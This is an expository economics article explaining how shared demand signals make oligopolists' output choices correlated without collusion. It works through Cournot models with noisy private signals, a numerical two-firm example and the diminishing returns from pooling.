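# Shared demand signals and correlated output choices in oligopoly

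## The market, the signals and the order of moves

An oligopoly is a market with only a few sellers, each large enough that its own decisions move the price. These firms usually have to decide how much to produce before they know how strong demand will be, and each has its own partial evidence, such as its order book, reports from its sales staff or a forecast it bought. In many industries a common body collects and shares such evidence. Kirby (1988), in *Trade associations as information exchange mechanisms*, names the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Forging Industry Association among others. These bodies periodically collect sales figures from firms, aggregate them and distribute the results, sometimes to anyone who pays and sometimes only to contributing firms.

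After firms see one another's demand figures, their production plans tend to rise and fall together, which an outsider could easily mistake for a cartel. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied this pattern with game-theoretic models in which each firm has a private, noisy estimate of demand, may announce it, and then chooses its output independently. Outputs in these models become correlated even though no firm has agreed to restrict production. The models are simple, but their results depend a good deal on what each firm knows and when.

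### Quantity competition

The underlying market model goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot, who in 1838 described two owners of mineral springs. The firms choose their quantities at the same time, bring them to market, and the price adjusts until buyers take everything. With linear demand the price is

P = a + θ − Q

where Q is the total output of all firms, a is a known number, and θ is the demand shock: the part of demand that no firm knows in advance, common to all of them and zero on average. Li (1985), in *Cournot Oligopoly with Information Sharing*, uses this form with a slope b in front of Q, which a change in the units of output turns into one. Li also sets production costs to zero. That is less drastic than it sounds, because a constant cost per unit can simply come off the intercept, as it does in Clarke (1983), in *Collusion and the incentives for information sharing*.

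Suppose for a moment that a firm knows θ and also knows R, the combined output of its rivals. Its profit is q(a + θ − R − q). One more unit earns the market price but lowers the price on every unit the firm already sells, and profit peaks where the two effects cancel, at a + θ − R − 2q = 0. The firm's best response is therefore

q = (a + θ − R) / 2

With a = 10 and θ = 0, a firm's best output is 3 if its rival produces 4, and 2 if its rival produces 6. Each extra unit from the rival lowers the firm's best output by half a unit. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer named such choices strategic substitutes in *Multimarket Oligopoly*. (Prices are more often strategic complements, since a rival's higher price usually gives a firm reason to raise its own.) Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, prove more generally that for any concave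 demand curve and convex costs, a firm's best output falls as its rival's rises, by less than one unit for each unit the rival adds.

When θ is uncertain, the firm has to put expectations in place of the things it does not know. Clarke, who treats the market as a Bayesian game in the sense of the game theorist John Harsanyi, separates two kinds of ignorance. A firm does not know the state of the market, and it does not know what its rivals believe about the state of the market. The second kind matters only because the firms are few and their information is private. So what a firm chooses is really a rule, an output for each signal it might receive. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of such rules, one per firm, in which each is best given the others. If s_i is firm i's signal, and E[x | s_i] means the average value of x among cases in which firm i sees s_i, the condition reads

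q_i(s_i) = (a + E[θ | s_i] − E[R | s_i]) / 2

where R now depends on the rivals' rules and on signals that firm i cannot see. Li proves that with linear demand, and estimates that are linear in the signals, exactly one such equilibrium exists, and that each firm's rule in it is a straight line in its information. This matters for the subject. With several equilibria one might suspect that outputs move together because firms have tacitly settled on one of them, and here there is nothing to settle on.

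### What a firm learns from its own signal

Each firm's private signal is the demand shock plus an error:

s_i = θ + ε_i

The error, or noise, averages zero and is independent of θ and of the other firms' errors. The signals are still correlated because they all contain the same θ.

A firm that sees a signal of 2 should not conclude that θ is 2. High signals come partly from strong demand and partly from lucky errors, so the firm has to shrink the signal towards the prior average of zero. To find out by how much, let v be the variance of θ and u the variance of the noise, and let the firm's estimate be w times its signal. Its mistake is then wε_i − (1 − w)θ, and the average squared mistake is w²u + (1 − w)²v. The weight that makes this smallest is w = v/(v + u), which gives

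E[θ | s_i] = s_i × v / (v + u)

If the noise is negligible, the weight is close to one and the firm's estimate of the shock is close to its signal. If the noise has three times the variance of the shock, the weight is a quarter.

The weight w is easier to use when written in terms of precision, which is one divided by the variance. It equals the precision of the signal's noise divided by the sum of that precision and the precision of the prior. The resulting estimate has a precision equal to the same sum, 1/v + 1/u. Because precisions add, they are the natural unit when firms combine several signals.

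The calculation finds the best estimate among those proportional to the signal. When the shock and the noise are normally distributed, no other estimate does better, and most of the literature assumes normality for that reason. But a normal variable has no lower bound, so prices and outputs can turn negative. Li prefers to assume only that the estimate is linear, which allows distributions with a lower bound on demand. Kirby keeps the normal distribution but notes that the results require only linearity. Xavier Vives points out in his textbook chapter *Aggregation of Information in Simple Market Mechanisms* that one can choose parameters that make negative values very rare.

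A firm also has to forecast its rival's signal. The rival's error is independent and averages zero, so the best forecast is the firm's own estimate of θ. A firm with an unusually high signal should therefore expect its rival's to be less unusual. Novshek and Sonnenschein, in one of the first papers on the subject, instead had each firm expect its rivals' signals to equal its own. Clarke points out that this assumption is consistent only with noiseless signals, and that Novshek and Sonnenschein's main result, that firms are indifferent between sharing their signals and not sharing them, holds only when firms are nearly certain about demand.

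### The order of moves

Kirby and Clarke use the same sequence, and Li's differs only in detail:

1. Each firm commits to a disclosure rule, that is, to announcing its signal or keeping it private.
2. Chance fixes θ, and each firm receives its private signal.
3. The firms that promised to announce do so, and the firms with access to the announcements read them.
4. All firms choose their quantities at the same time.
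5. The price settles at a + θ − Q and the firms collect their profits.

In Li's version, an "outside agency" handles step 3, and a firm may commit to release only part of its information, much as a company might report half of its survey responses. The announced signals form the pool. If all signals are equally precise, their average carries the same information about θ as the full list, so a trade association can send back only the average.

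The rules also determine who can see the pooled signals. Under open access, as in Li's model, every firm sees them, whether or not it contributed. Under reciprocal access, which Kirby studies, only contributors do. Currarini and Feri, in their survey *Information sharing in oligopoly*, call these the strategic and the contractual model. The access rule strongly affects a firm's incentive to disclose, because a firm that withholds its signal loses access to the pool only under reciprocal access. Kirby and Clarke also assume that announcements are truthful. Kirby justifies this by arguing that firms may be able to check one another's reports, or that a single firm can do little to distort an aggregate.

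The results depend on step 1 coming before step 2. A firm that commits before it has seen anything cannot make its choice depend on its signal, so rivals learn nothing about demand from that choice. If firms instead decide after seeing their signals, a firm with a low signal wants to disclose it, because rivals who expect weak demand will produce less. A firm with a high signal would rather withhold it. Rivals who understand this will read silence as a sign of strong demand, which gives firms with middling signals a reason to disclose too. Currarini and Feri describe this unravelling for private information about costs, where the low-cost firms disclose first. Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura (1990), in *Strategic Information Revelation*, give sufficient conditions for all private information to be revealed, provided that firms can certify their statements.

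In most of the literature, firms commit to sharing or withholding their signals before they see them. In related work on private costs, Goltsman and Pavlov (2012), in *Communication in Cournot Oligopoly*, name Okuno-Fujiwara and colleagues as the exception. The convention seems reasonable for trade associations, since a firm that joins a monthly reporting scheme decides once and then reports good months and bad ones alike. The convention fits much less well when an executive decides on the day whether to tell the press what the company expects of next year's market.

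### Quantities as capacities

Few firms bring their output to an auctioneer. They build plants and post prices, as Kirby concedes, and competing on price can give a very different result from competing on quantity. If two firms sell the same good, have unlimited supply and post prices, each undercuts the other until the price equals cost. Kreps and Scheinkman illustrate the difference with demand p = A − q and a cost of c per unit. Two firms competing on quantity end up with a price of (A + 2c)/3, while two firms competing on price end up with c.

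"Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes" (Kreps and Scheinkman, 1983) shows how quantity competition can describe firms that post prices. Two firms first build capacity. After seeing each other's capacity, they post prices, and customers buy from the cheaper firm until it runs out. If demand is concave and the marginal cost of capacity is positive, the only equilibrium outcome is the Cournot one, in which each firm builds capacity equal to its Cournot quantity and both post the price that just sells it all.

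The reason lies in the second stage. At the Cournot capacities, neither firm gains by undercutting, since it already sells everything it can make. Neither gains by raising its price, since the building cost is already spent and selling less would lower its profit. If one firm has built much more than its rival, both randomise over prices, and the larger firm's expected revenue is the most it could earn from the customers its rival leaves unserved. Surplus capacity costs money to build but doesn't increase that revenue, so neither firm builds it in equilibrium. If capacity is free, this argument fails and other equilibria appear, including one in which both firms overbuild and charge nothing for the product.

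These results assume that demand is known. Kreps and Scheinkman end their paper with a conjecture from colleagues that noise in demand would change the result dramatically, and later work largely supports it. In Reynolds and Wilson's *Bertrand-Edgeworth competition, demand uncertainty, and asymmetric outcomes* (2000), firms choose capacity before they observe demand and set prices afterwards. Once demand varies by more than a threshold amount, no equilibrium exists in which two identical firms choose the same capacity with certainty. The smaller firm does not want to match the larger one, because extra capacity would reduce its expected revenue when demand is weak. In *Endogenous Capacities and Price Competition* (2007), De Frutos and Fabra explain that the larger firm prices more aggressively when the smaller one adds capacity, though they study only the special case in which buyers' demand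 does not respond to price. They also attribute the lack of a symmetric equilibrium to price competition, since one does exist if firms choose quantities after building capacity.

Behrens and Lijesen (2012), in *Capacity Choice under Uncertainty with Product Differentiation*, find that in the middle range of demand one firm can raise its price and leave the other at full capacity, so no pair of fixed prices is stable. When demand is very low, neither firm is short of capacity, and ordinary price competition follows. When demand is high, both sell out, as in Kreps and Scheinkman.

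With linear demand, we can calculate how much demand can vary before the equivalence fails. Suppose two firms have each built the Cournot capacity (A − c)/3. Once that cost is sunk, each firm still wants to sell everything as long as its capacity is no more than its best response to the rival's, which is half of A + θ − (A − c)/3. This holds when θ ≥ −c, so demand can fall below its average by up to the unit cost of capacity before the firms begin to undercut each other. This fits the general result in Lepore (2012), *Cournot outcomes under Bertrand–Edgeworth competition with demand uncertainty*, that the Cournot outcome survives if fluctuations in market size are small relative to the cost of capacity. Otherwise it survives only in the unusual case where demand is very likely to be huge and otherwise tiny.

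In the Kreps and Scheinkman game, each firm sees the other's capacity before it sets a price, so a firm that built according to its private signal would reveal that signal. Treating output as capacity is therefore an approximation, and a decent one where demand varies little relative to the cost of building capacity. It is safer to think of output as a quantity that firms have already committed to and must sell at whatever price it fetches.

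### The running example

One numerical example is enough to follow the theory. Two firms produce at no cost. Equivalently, they have a constant unit cost that has already been subtracted from the demand intercept, leaving 10.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Known part of the demand intercept | a | 10 |
| Demand shock | θ | mean 0, variance 1 |
| Noise in each firm's signal | ε_i | mean 0, variance 1, independent across firms |
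| Private signal | s_i | θ + ε_i, variance 2 |
| Firm i's estimate of θ from its own signal | | s_i / 2, error variance 1/2 |

The demand shock and the signal noise are both normally distributed. With these parameter values, prices are negative in fewer than one in a million draws, which is too rare to matter.

The firm gives its signal a weight of one half because the signal's noise has the same variance as the prior, which makes the two equally informative. Suppose firm 1 sees a signal of 2. It estimates that θ is 1, and it expects firm 2 to have seen a signal of 1 and therefore to estimate that θ is 1/2. Firm 1 is far from sure of this, because firm 2's signal has a variance of 3/2 conditional on firm 1's. Firm 2 may have seen 0, in which case it expects average demand.

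## How announcements make output choices move together

Firm 1 has seen a demand signal of 2 and must decide how much to produce. It has an estimate of demand but not of firm 2's output, which depends on a signal that firm 1 cannot see. An announcement changes only what a firm knows when it chooses its output. The demand curve and costs stay the same, and each firm still maximizes only its own profit. We can therefore find the effect of announcements by solving the same game several times with different information.

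Li solves the model for any number of firms and any pattern of disclosure, and calls the algebra "tedious but, fortunately, not very difficult". With two firms, the algebra is short.

### Neither firm announces

The equilibrium rule is a straight line in the firm's information, so write firm i's rule as q_i = m + k s_i, with m and k still unknown. Firm 1's condition for a best output, multiplied through by two, is

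2q_1 = 10 + E[θ | s_1] − E[q_2 | s_1]

Firm 1 puts both θ and firm 2's signal at s_1/2, so it expects firm 2 to produce m + k s_1/2. Substituting gives

2m + 2k s_1 = 10 + s_1/2 − m − k s_1/2

This must hold for every signal that firm 1 might receive, which is possible only if the constants on the two sides are equal and the multipliers of s_1 are equal too:

- 2m = 10 − m, so m = 10/3
- 2k = 1/2 − k/2, so k = 1/5

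Economists call this matching coefficients. *Aggregation of Information in Simple Market Mechanisms* uses the same method for a market of very many small firms. Here it gives

q_i = 10/3 + s_i/5

Firm 1 sees a signal of 2 and produces 3.73 units. It would have produced 3.33 if it had seen 0. Clarke's formula for two firms, which also covers signals of unequal precision, gives the same answer, with output rising by 2/5 of a unit for each unit of estimated demand and the estimate equal to half the signal.

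The firms' outputs are correlated even before they share any signals. Each firm's output is a linear function of its own signal, so the correlation between outputs equals the correlation between signals. Each signal has a variance of 2, and both include θ, which has a variance of 1, so the correlation is 0.5. In *Product Differentiation, Uncertainty and Price Coordination in Oligopoly*, Raith (1996) builds a general model that includes nearly all the earlier ones as special cases, and finds the same equality when no firm shares its signal.

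### Only firm 1 announces

Firm 2 now has two signals, each as informative as the prior, so its estimate of θ is (s_1 + s_2)/3. It can also work out firm 1's output exactly, because it knows the one signal on which that output depends. Firm 1 knows only what it knew before. The two conditions are

2q_2 = 10 + (s_1 + s_2)/3 − q_1

2q_1 = 10 + s_1/2 − E[q_2 | s_1]

Write the rules as q_1 = m_1 + k s_1 and q_2 = m_2 + g s_1 + h s_2. Firm 2's condition requires 2h = 1/3 and 2g = 1/3 − k. Firm 1 expects s_2 to be half of s_1, so its condition requires 2k = 1/2 − g − h/2. The solution is h = 1/6, k = 1/6 and g = 1/12, and both constants are again 10/3:

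q_1 = 10/3 + s_1/6

q_2 = 10/3 + s_1/12 + s_2/6

Firm 1's response to its own signal has dropped from 1/5 to 1/6, even though it has learned nothing new, because firm 2 now acts on that signal too. When firm 1 did not announce its signal, it expected firm 2's output to rise by 1/10 for each extra unit in the signal. Now it expects a rise of 1/6, which leaves less of any extra demand for firm 1.

Firm 2 gives its own signal twice the weight of the announced one, even though the two signals are equally good evidence about demand. It does so because firm 1 is already producing in response to s_1, and nobody else is producing in response to s_2. Currarini and Feri call this a congestion effect, meaning that the more a firm's rivals use a signal, the less the firm wants to use it.

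Firm 2's rule can also be rearranged as

q_2 = 10/3 + s_1/6 + ½ × [(s_1 + s_2)/3 − s_1/2]

The first two terms are firm 1's output. The bracket is how much firm 2's own signal changes the demand estimate based on s_1 alone. Firm 1 cannot react to this revision, so firm 2 responds to it as a monopolist would, changing its output by half a unit for each unit of revision. The revision is uncorrelated with s_1, so firm 2's output is firm 1's output plus an uncorrelated term. The shared part has a variance of 1/18 and the uncorrelated term a variance of 1/24, so the correlation between the outputs is the square root of 4/7, or about 0.76.

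### Both firms announce

Both firms now have the same estimate of θ, which is μ = (s_1 + s_2)/3, and neither has to guess what the other knows:

2q_1 = 10 + μ − q_2

2q_2 = 10 + μ − q_1

Subtracting one line from the other shows that q_1 = q_2, and then

q_1 = q_2 = (10 + μ)/3

The two firms' outputs have a correlation of 1, though neither firm is copying the other or keeping a promise. If firm 2 produces (10 + μ)/3, firm 1 earns the most by producing half of what remains, which is ½[10 + μ − (10 + μ)/3] = (10 + μ)/3.

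| | Neither announces | Only firm 1 announces | Both announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's output | 10/3 + s_1/5 | 10/3 + s_1/6 | 10/3 + (s_1 + s_2)/9 |
| Firm 2's output | 10/3 + s_2/5 | 10/3 + s_1/12 + s_2/6 | 10/3 + (s_1 + s_2)/9 |
| Standard deviation, firm 1 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Standard deviation, firm 2 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Correlation of outputs | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Outputs if s_1 = 2 and s_2 = 0 | 3.73 and 3.33 | 3.67 and 3.50 | 3.56 and 3.56 |

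### Better estimates and shared news

Announcements affect output in two opposing ways. They improve a firm's estimate of demand, so it responds to demand more strongly. But when a firm knows its rival has the same news, it responds less, because it expects the rival to expand as well.

To isolate the effect of shared news, keep the quality of firm 1's information fixed and change only what firm 2 knows. Suppose firm 1 has one signal with the usual precision. If firm 2 has no signal at all, it produces 10/3 whatever happens, and firm 1's output rises by 1/4 for each unit of its signal. If firm 2 has a separate signal of its own, the response is 1/5, as above. If both firms see the very same signal and nothing else, it is 1/6. Firm 1 has the same estimate of demand in each case. If ρ is the correlation between the two firms' signals, and w is the weight that a firm gives its signal when it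 estimates θ, the response is

k = w / (2 + ρ)

which falls as ρ rises. Raith derives the version for n firms, in which (n − 1)ρ takes the place of ρ, and takes the explanation from Vives (1984), in *Duopoly information equilibrium*. A firm with a high signal infers that its rivals probably have high signals too and will supply more, and since quantities are strategic substitutes it holds back. With strategic complements the same knowledge would make the firm respond more.

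Novshek and Sonnenschein assume that each firm expects its rival's signal to equal its own, which in effect sets ρ to 1 for firms that have shared nothing. Clarke shows that such firms would respond to their private estimates exactly as firms with pooled information respond to theirs, with 1/3 of a unit of output per unit of estimated demand instead of 2/5. They would hold back to make room for a rival whose news is, on average, less extreme than their own.

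When both firms announce, pooling makes the estimate of θ more responsive to the true value, so the estimate's standard deviation rises from 0.71 to 0.82. But each firm now responds to a unit of estimated demand with only 1/3 of a unit of output. These two effects nearly cancel, and the standard deviation of one firm's output barely changes, from 0.28 to 0.27. However, the two firms' outputs now rise and fall at the same time.

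Announcements change the market as a whole a little. Without them, total output rises by 0.40 on average for each unit of the demand shock θ, and with two announcements it rises by 0.44. If both firms knew θ exactly, it would rise by 0.67. Because supply tracks demand better with announcements, the standard deviation of total output rises from 0.49 to 0.54, while that of the price falls from 0.66 to 0.64.

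### Average output does not change

Both signals average zero, so every rule in the table has an average of 10/3. This is no accident of the example. Take firm 1's condition and average it over all the signals that could occur. A firm's estimates of θ average out to the average of θ, which is zero, however good or bad the estimates are. In the same way its forecasts of firm 2's output average out to firm 2's average output. What remains is

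2 × (average q_1) = 10 − (average q_2)

and the matching equation for firm 2. Information has dropped out, and both averages must be 10/3. In Li's solution for n firms, likewise, the constant term is a/((n + 1)b) no matter who discloses or how much.

Average total output is therefore 20/3 in all three regimes, whereas a cartel maximising joint profit would produce 5. Announcements change how outputs vary around their average but not the average itself. If an industry's average output falls after it starts a reporting scheme, with demand and costs unchanged, this mechanism cannot be the reason.

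The result depends on linear demand and on firms never wanting to produce a negative amount. An example in *Aggregation of Information in Simple Market Mechanisms* breaks the second condition. The market has very many small firms, the price net of cost is θ − x, where x is average output, and θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. Each firm sees a signal that is right with a known probability, say three-quarters. Firms with a low signal would like to produce a negative amount, so they produce zero. With that probability, firms with a high signal produce 1.2, so average output is 0.9 when demand is high and 0.3 when it is low, or 0.6 overall. If the firms pooled their signals, they would know θ and produce 1 or 0, which averages 0.5. Here sharing reduces average output by a sixth without any collusion. In the running example, firms want to produce a negative amount so rarely that it does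 not matter, but it might in an industry that regularly shuts plants in bad years.

### Correlation without announcements

Outputs can be highly correlated even when no firm has announced anything. In the running example, the correlation is 0.5 without announcements because both signals contain θ. It can be higher if the errors in the signals are also related. Raith's *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, following Gal-Or (1985), allows for this and gives the example of public business-cycle forecasts that feed into every firm's own estimate.

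Suppose that half the variance of each firm's noise comes from such a common source. The signals then have a correlation of 0.75, and so do the outputs, which is almost as high as when firm 1 announces in the original example. Each firm's response falls from 1/5 to 2/11. The firms cannot tell strong demand from a shared error, so they overproduce together when the common source overstates demand. If they then announce their signals, the correlation between their outputs still rises to 1, as Raith proves for any demand shock common to all firms. But pooling the signals cannot average away the error they share.

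At the opposite extreme, θ is the sum of two independent regional shocks, and each firm observes only the shock in its own region. Because neither firm can use its own shock to predict the other's, each changes its output by half a unit per unit of its own shock, and the outputs are uncorrelated. If both firms announce their shocks, each produces (10 + θ)/3 and the correlation rises from 0 to 1. Currarini and Feri use a noisier version of this structure, which they also take from Gal-Or, because firms then can't infer anything about rivals' signals from their own.

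### A published forecast

Suppose now that the firms stay silent and a government statistics office publishes a forecast f = θ + ε_0, whose error has a variance of 1 and is independent of the firms' errors. The forecast is then exactly as precise as one firm's signal. Each firm has two pieces of evidence and estimates θ at (f + s_i)/3, which is also its best forecast of the other firm's signal. Matching coefficients gives

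q_i = 10/3 + 2f/21 + s_i/7

As with the announced signal, firms put less weight on the evidence they share (2/21, or about 0.10) than on the evidence they hold privately (1/7, or about 0.14). The correlation between outputs is 58/76, again about 0.76, so a public forecast as good as one firm's signal produces about the same correlation as an announcement by one firm. If the firms had no private signals and relied only on the forecast, the correlation would be 1.

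This makes announcements hard to detect from output data. A correlation of 0.76 could come from one firm's press release, an official forecast or market research that both firms bought. To tell these apart, an investigator would need to know what information the firms had and when they got it. Even a change in correlation after a trade association starts an information-sharing scheme would be hard to interpret if official statistics improved in the same years.

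### Private costs

Announcements do not always push outputs in the same direction. Suppose that demand is known and that the firms are instead uncertain about each other's costs. Let c_i be the amount by which firm i's unit cost is above its average. Each firm knows its own cost exactly, and the two costs are independent. Without sharing, firm 1 expects firm 2 to produce 10/3 and chooses

q_1 = 10/3 − c_1/2

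The outputs are then uncorrelated. If the firms tell each other their costs, the solution is

q_1 = 10/3 − 2c_1/3 + c_2/3

and the same with the labels swapped for firm 2. The correlation is now −0.8. When firm 2 has a bad year for costs, firm 1 knows that firm 2 will produce less and expands. Firm 2, knowing that firm 1 will expand, cuts back even further than it would have done in private. The average is 10/3 once more.

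The firms' costs may be correlated, for instance because both buy the same raw material. If the cost correlation is r, the output correlation is r without sharing and (5r − 4)/(5 − 4r) with sharing. The correlation with sharing is lower for every r below 1, but it is negative only when r is below 0.8.

Raith distinguishes two ways a firm can react to shared information to explain why cost and demand signals have different effects. A firm makes direct adjustments when it learns more about its own profit function, and strategic adjustments when it learns more about what rivals will do. When firms share signals about a common demand shock, they make both, and the direct adjustments move all outputs the same way. When each firm already knows its own cost exactly, learning a rival's cost only helps it predict the rival's output. The firms then make only strategic adjustments, which make outputs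 less correlated when outputs are strategic substitutes. If the firms instead set prices that are strategic complements, sharing costs would make their choices more correlated.

Raith uses this to criticise the usual account, in which sharing information affects profits by making firms better informed about market conditions and by changing the correlation of their strategies. The account works well for common demand shocks, but in the cost case firms learn nothing new about their own conditions, and the change in correlation itself needs explaining.

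### What "correlated strategies" means

In game theory, correlated strategies often means that players randomise jointly or follow signals from a common device. The term has a simpler meaning in the literature on information sharing. The strategies in Clarke and in *Duopoly information equilibrium* are rules of the kind solved for above. Pooling information makes quantity decisions "more highly correlated", as Clarke puts it, because the firms' rules then have the same input. Raith computes the correlation across all possible draws of demand and noise, before the firms have observed anything.

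The correlation is therefore a property of outputs over many possible months. In any single month there are only two outputs, and each firm has chosen its own. Firm 1 could change its rule without asking firm 2, but it has no reason to, because the rule is already its best reply. No device recommends outputs to the firms, as one would in a correlated equilibrium. Clarke divides collusion into two steps, pooling estimates and then jointly restricting production. The correlation of 1 in the running example requires only the pooling.

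## How the pooled estimate improves as more firms announce

When both firms in the running example announce, the remaining variance of the demand shock falls from a half to a third. Most trade associations have more than two members, so it matters how fast the estimate improves as further firms join. In this section k counts the firms that announce. (In the last section it was a firm's response to its signal.)

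### Independent errors

The average of k signals is θ plus the average of k errors. If the errors are independent, their sum has a variance of ku, and dividing the sum by k divides its variance by k², which leaves u/k. The average is therefore like one signal with quieter noise, and the rule for a single signal applies with u/k in place of u. If s̄ is the average of the announced signals,

E[θ | pool] = s̄ × v / (v + u/k)

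precision of the estimate = 1/v + k/u

Each announcement adds 1/u to the precision, however many came before it.

Firms lose no information about θ if they see only the average signal. With normal errors, the likelihood of a list of signals given θ depends on the sum of the squared distances (s_i − θ)². That sum equals k(s̄ − θ)² plus the squared distances of the signals from their own average. The second part does not contain θ, so it does not help firms estimate θ. Signals of 3 and 1 therefore lead to the same estimate as signals of 2 and 2. A firm that was unsure how noisy the signals were should trust a scattered list less, but in these models firms know u exactly. Li reaches the same conclusion without normality, by assuming that estimates are linear in the signals.

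If some signals are more precise than others, the best summary weights each signal by its precision. Suppose firm 1's noise has a variance of 1 and firm 2's has a variance of 1/3. The best combination gives firm 2's signal three times the weight of firm 1's and has a precision of 4. The plain average has a noise variance of (1 + 1/3)/4 = 1/3, so its precision is 3, the same as that of firm 2's signal alone. An outsider who sees only the plain average therefore loses a quarter of the available precision. Firm 2 loses nothing, because it can work out firm 1's signal from the average and its own signal.

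Precisions still add when an intermediary alters the reports. Liu and Rahimian (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition*, study a platform that adds random noise to each report before combining them and may also have its own demand signal. If the added noise has variance m, each report contributes a precision of 1/(u + m) instead of 1/u, and the platform's signal contributes its own precision. When u and m both equal 1, four masked reports add as much precision as two unmasked ones.

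### Diminishing returns

In the running example both variances are 1, so the precision of the pooled estimate is 1 + k and the remaining variance of θ is 1/(1 + k). The last column gives the remaining variance for a firm that reads the pool but keeps its own signal private.

| Announcers (k) | Precision of pooled estimate | Remaining variance, pool only | Remaining variance, pool plus one private signal |
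|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Each announcement raises precision by the same amount but reduces the variance by less than the one before. The first announcer removes half of the original variance, the second removes a sixth and the ninth about a ninetieth. Kirby measures this improvement with "accuracy", the share of the variance in demand that the signals explain. If one signal has accuracy G, n signals have accuracy nG/(1 + (n − 1)G), which is n/(n + 1) in the example.

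How soon the gains run out depends on the quality of the signals. To bring the remaining variance down to a fraction f of its original value, an industry needs

k = (u/v) × (1/f − 1)

announcers. For f = 0.1 that is nine firms when the noise has the same variance as the shock, and 36 firms when it has four times that variance. An oligopoly of five or six firms with poor signals will still be quite uncertain after everyone has announced.

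### What a silent firm knows

Under open access, an announcer has k signals, including its own. A silent firm has the same k signals plus its own private one, so its estimate has a precision of 1/v + (k + 1)/u. The silent firm's estimate is always more precise than an announcer's, and the difference is largest when few firms announce. With one announcer, the remaining variance is 0.50 for the announcer and 0.33 for a silent firm, while with nine announcers the variances are 0.10 and 0.09.

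A firm learns nothing by announcing its own signal. Suppose four of five firms announce. The fifth has a remaining variance of 0.17 whether or not it announces, and announcing only lowers the other four firms' variance from 0.20 to 0.17. Under reciprocal access, where only firms that announce see the others' signals, the fifth firm would have a variance of 0.50 if it stayed silent and 0.17 if it announced.

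### Errors that firms have in common

Pooling cannot average away an error that firms share, as the last section noted, and this limits how precise the pool can become. Let ρ now be the correlation between two firms' errors (in the last section it was the correlation between their signals). When ρ is positive, one can think of each error as a common part with variance ρu and a part peculiar to the firm with variance (1 − ρ)u. Averaging shrinks only the second part, so the noise in the average has variance

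ρu + (1 − ρ)u/k

and the precision of the average is

k / (u(1 + (k − 1)ρ))

This can never exceed 1/(ρu), however many firms announce. For u = 1 the numbers are:

| Announcers (k) | Precision of average, ρ = 0 | Precision of average, ρ = 0.25 | Remaining variance of θ, ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.29 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 9 | 3 | 0.25 |
| No limit | No limit | 4 | 0.20 |

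With a correlation of only 0.25, nine announcements are as informative as three independent ones, and a thousand would be as informative as slightly fewer than four. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, likewise describe a set of dependent sources as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. They find that the difference in precision between dependent and independent sources can be remarkably large.

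Firms that overlook the correlation are far too confident in their estimate. If they treat nine such signals as independent, they give the average a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.75 and believe that the remaining variance is 0.10, when it is actually 0.28. The estimate itself is only slightly worse than the best possible one, which has a remaining variance of 0.25.

Errors can also be negatively correlated, and then pooling improves the estimate more than the formula for independent errors suggests. If customers switch between two suppliers, one order book overstates demand when the other understates it, and adding them removes part of the error. With ρ = −0.5, the average of two signals has a precision of 4. This may be a good reason for an association to collect orders in particular.

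### Industry output when nobody announces

The pool improves each firm's estimate, but it may do much less for the industry's total output. In Li's model no firm chooses to announce, and Li asks how far total output then lies from what the same firms would produce if they had pooled everything. Write R = 1/v for the precision of the prior and T = n/u for the total precision of all n firms' signals. With a demand slope of one, pooled output minus unshared output is

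n(n − 1)TR s̄ / [(n + 1)(T + R)((n + 1)T + 2nR)]

The gap has the same sign as the average signal, so without announcements the industry expands too little on good news and contracts too little on bad. The denominator contains T twice and the numerator only once, so the gap goes to zero as total information grows, whether because there are more firms or because each firm's signal gets better.

In the running example, total output rises by n/(n + 3) for each unit of the average signal without announcements, and by (n/(n + 1))² with them:

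| Firms (n) | Nobody announces | Everyone announces | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.444 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.625 | 0.694 | 0.069 |
| 9 | 0.750 | 0.810 | 0.060 |
| 100 | 0.971 | 0.980 | 0.009 |

The gap widens up to five firms and then closes, so the convergence says little about a typical oligopoly.

The gap closes even though each of a hundred firms still has only its own signal and discounts it by half. The errors in the signals cancel when the firms' outputs are added together, so total output depends on the average signal even though nobody has calculated it. As in the two-firm case, each firm also responds more strongly to its own estimate than it would if the signals were pooled. With n firms, the response is 2/(n + 3) instead of 1/(n + 1), which makes it nearly twice as strong when n is large.

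*Aggregation of Information in Simple Market Mechanisms* gives a short argument for the limiting case. Take a market of very many small firms with no costs. Demand is either high or low, and each firm's signal is right with probability 3/4. A firm that expected a positive price would expand without limit, so in equilibrium the expected price must be zero after either signal:

¾ × (price when demand is high) + ¼ × (price when demand is low) = 0

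¼ × (price when demand is high) + ¾ × (price when demand is low) = 0

Both equations hold only if both prices are zero, so the price equals cost in each state, as it would if every firm knew demand. This argument holds only if firms produce something after either signal. It fails in the earlier example, where firms with a low signal shut down, because the expected price after a low signal can then be negative.

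Palfrey (1985), in *Uncertainty Resolution, Private Information Aggregation and the Cournot Competitive Limit*, proves a similar result for firms with private information about a common production cost and an unknown demand curve. As the number of firms grows, the price converges to the perfectly competitive price, and aggregate outcomes are as if the firms had shared all their information.

This convergence applies only to industry totals. Even in an industry of a hundred firms, the correlation between any two firms' outputs is still 0.5 without announcements and 1 with them, as found earlier. So in a large industry, announcements mainly change which firms produce the output, and the effect would be hard to notice from industry totals alone.

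The two totals still converge when firms' signals share errors, but to the same wrong figure. With u = 1 and ρ = 0.25, the part of the demand shock that the industry fails to anticipate has a variance of 0.2 even with an unlimited number of firms.

### Rising marginal costs

*Aggregation of Information in Large Cournot Markets* (Vives, 1988) shows that large markets with quantity competition do not use firms' information efficiently, except possibly under constant returns to scale. In that case each extra unit costs the same to make, so it does not matter which firm makes it.

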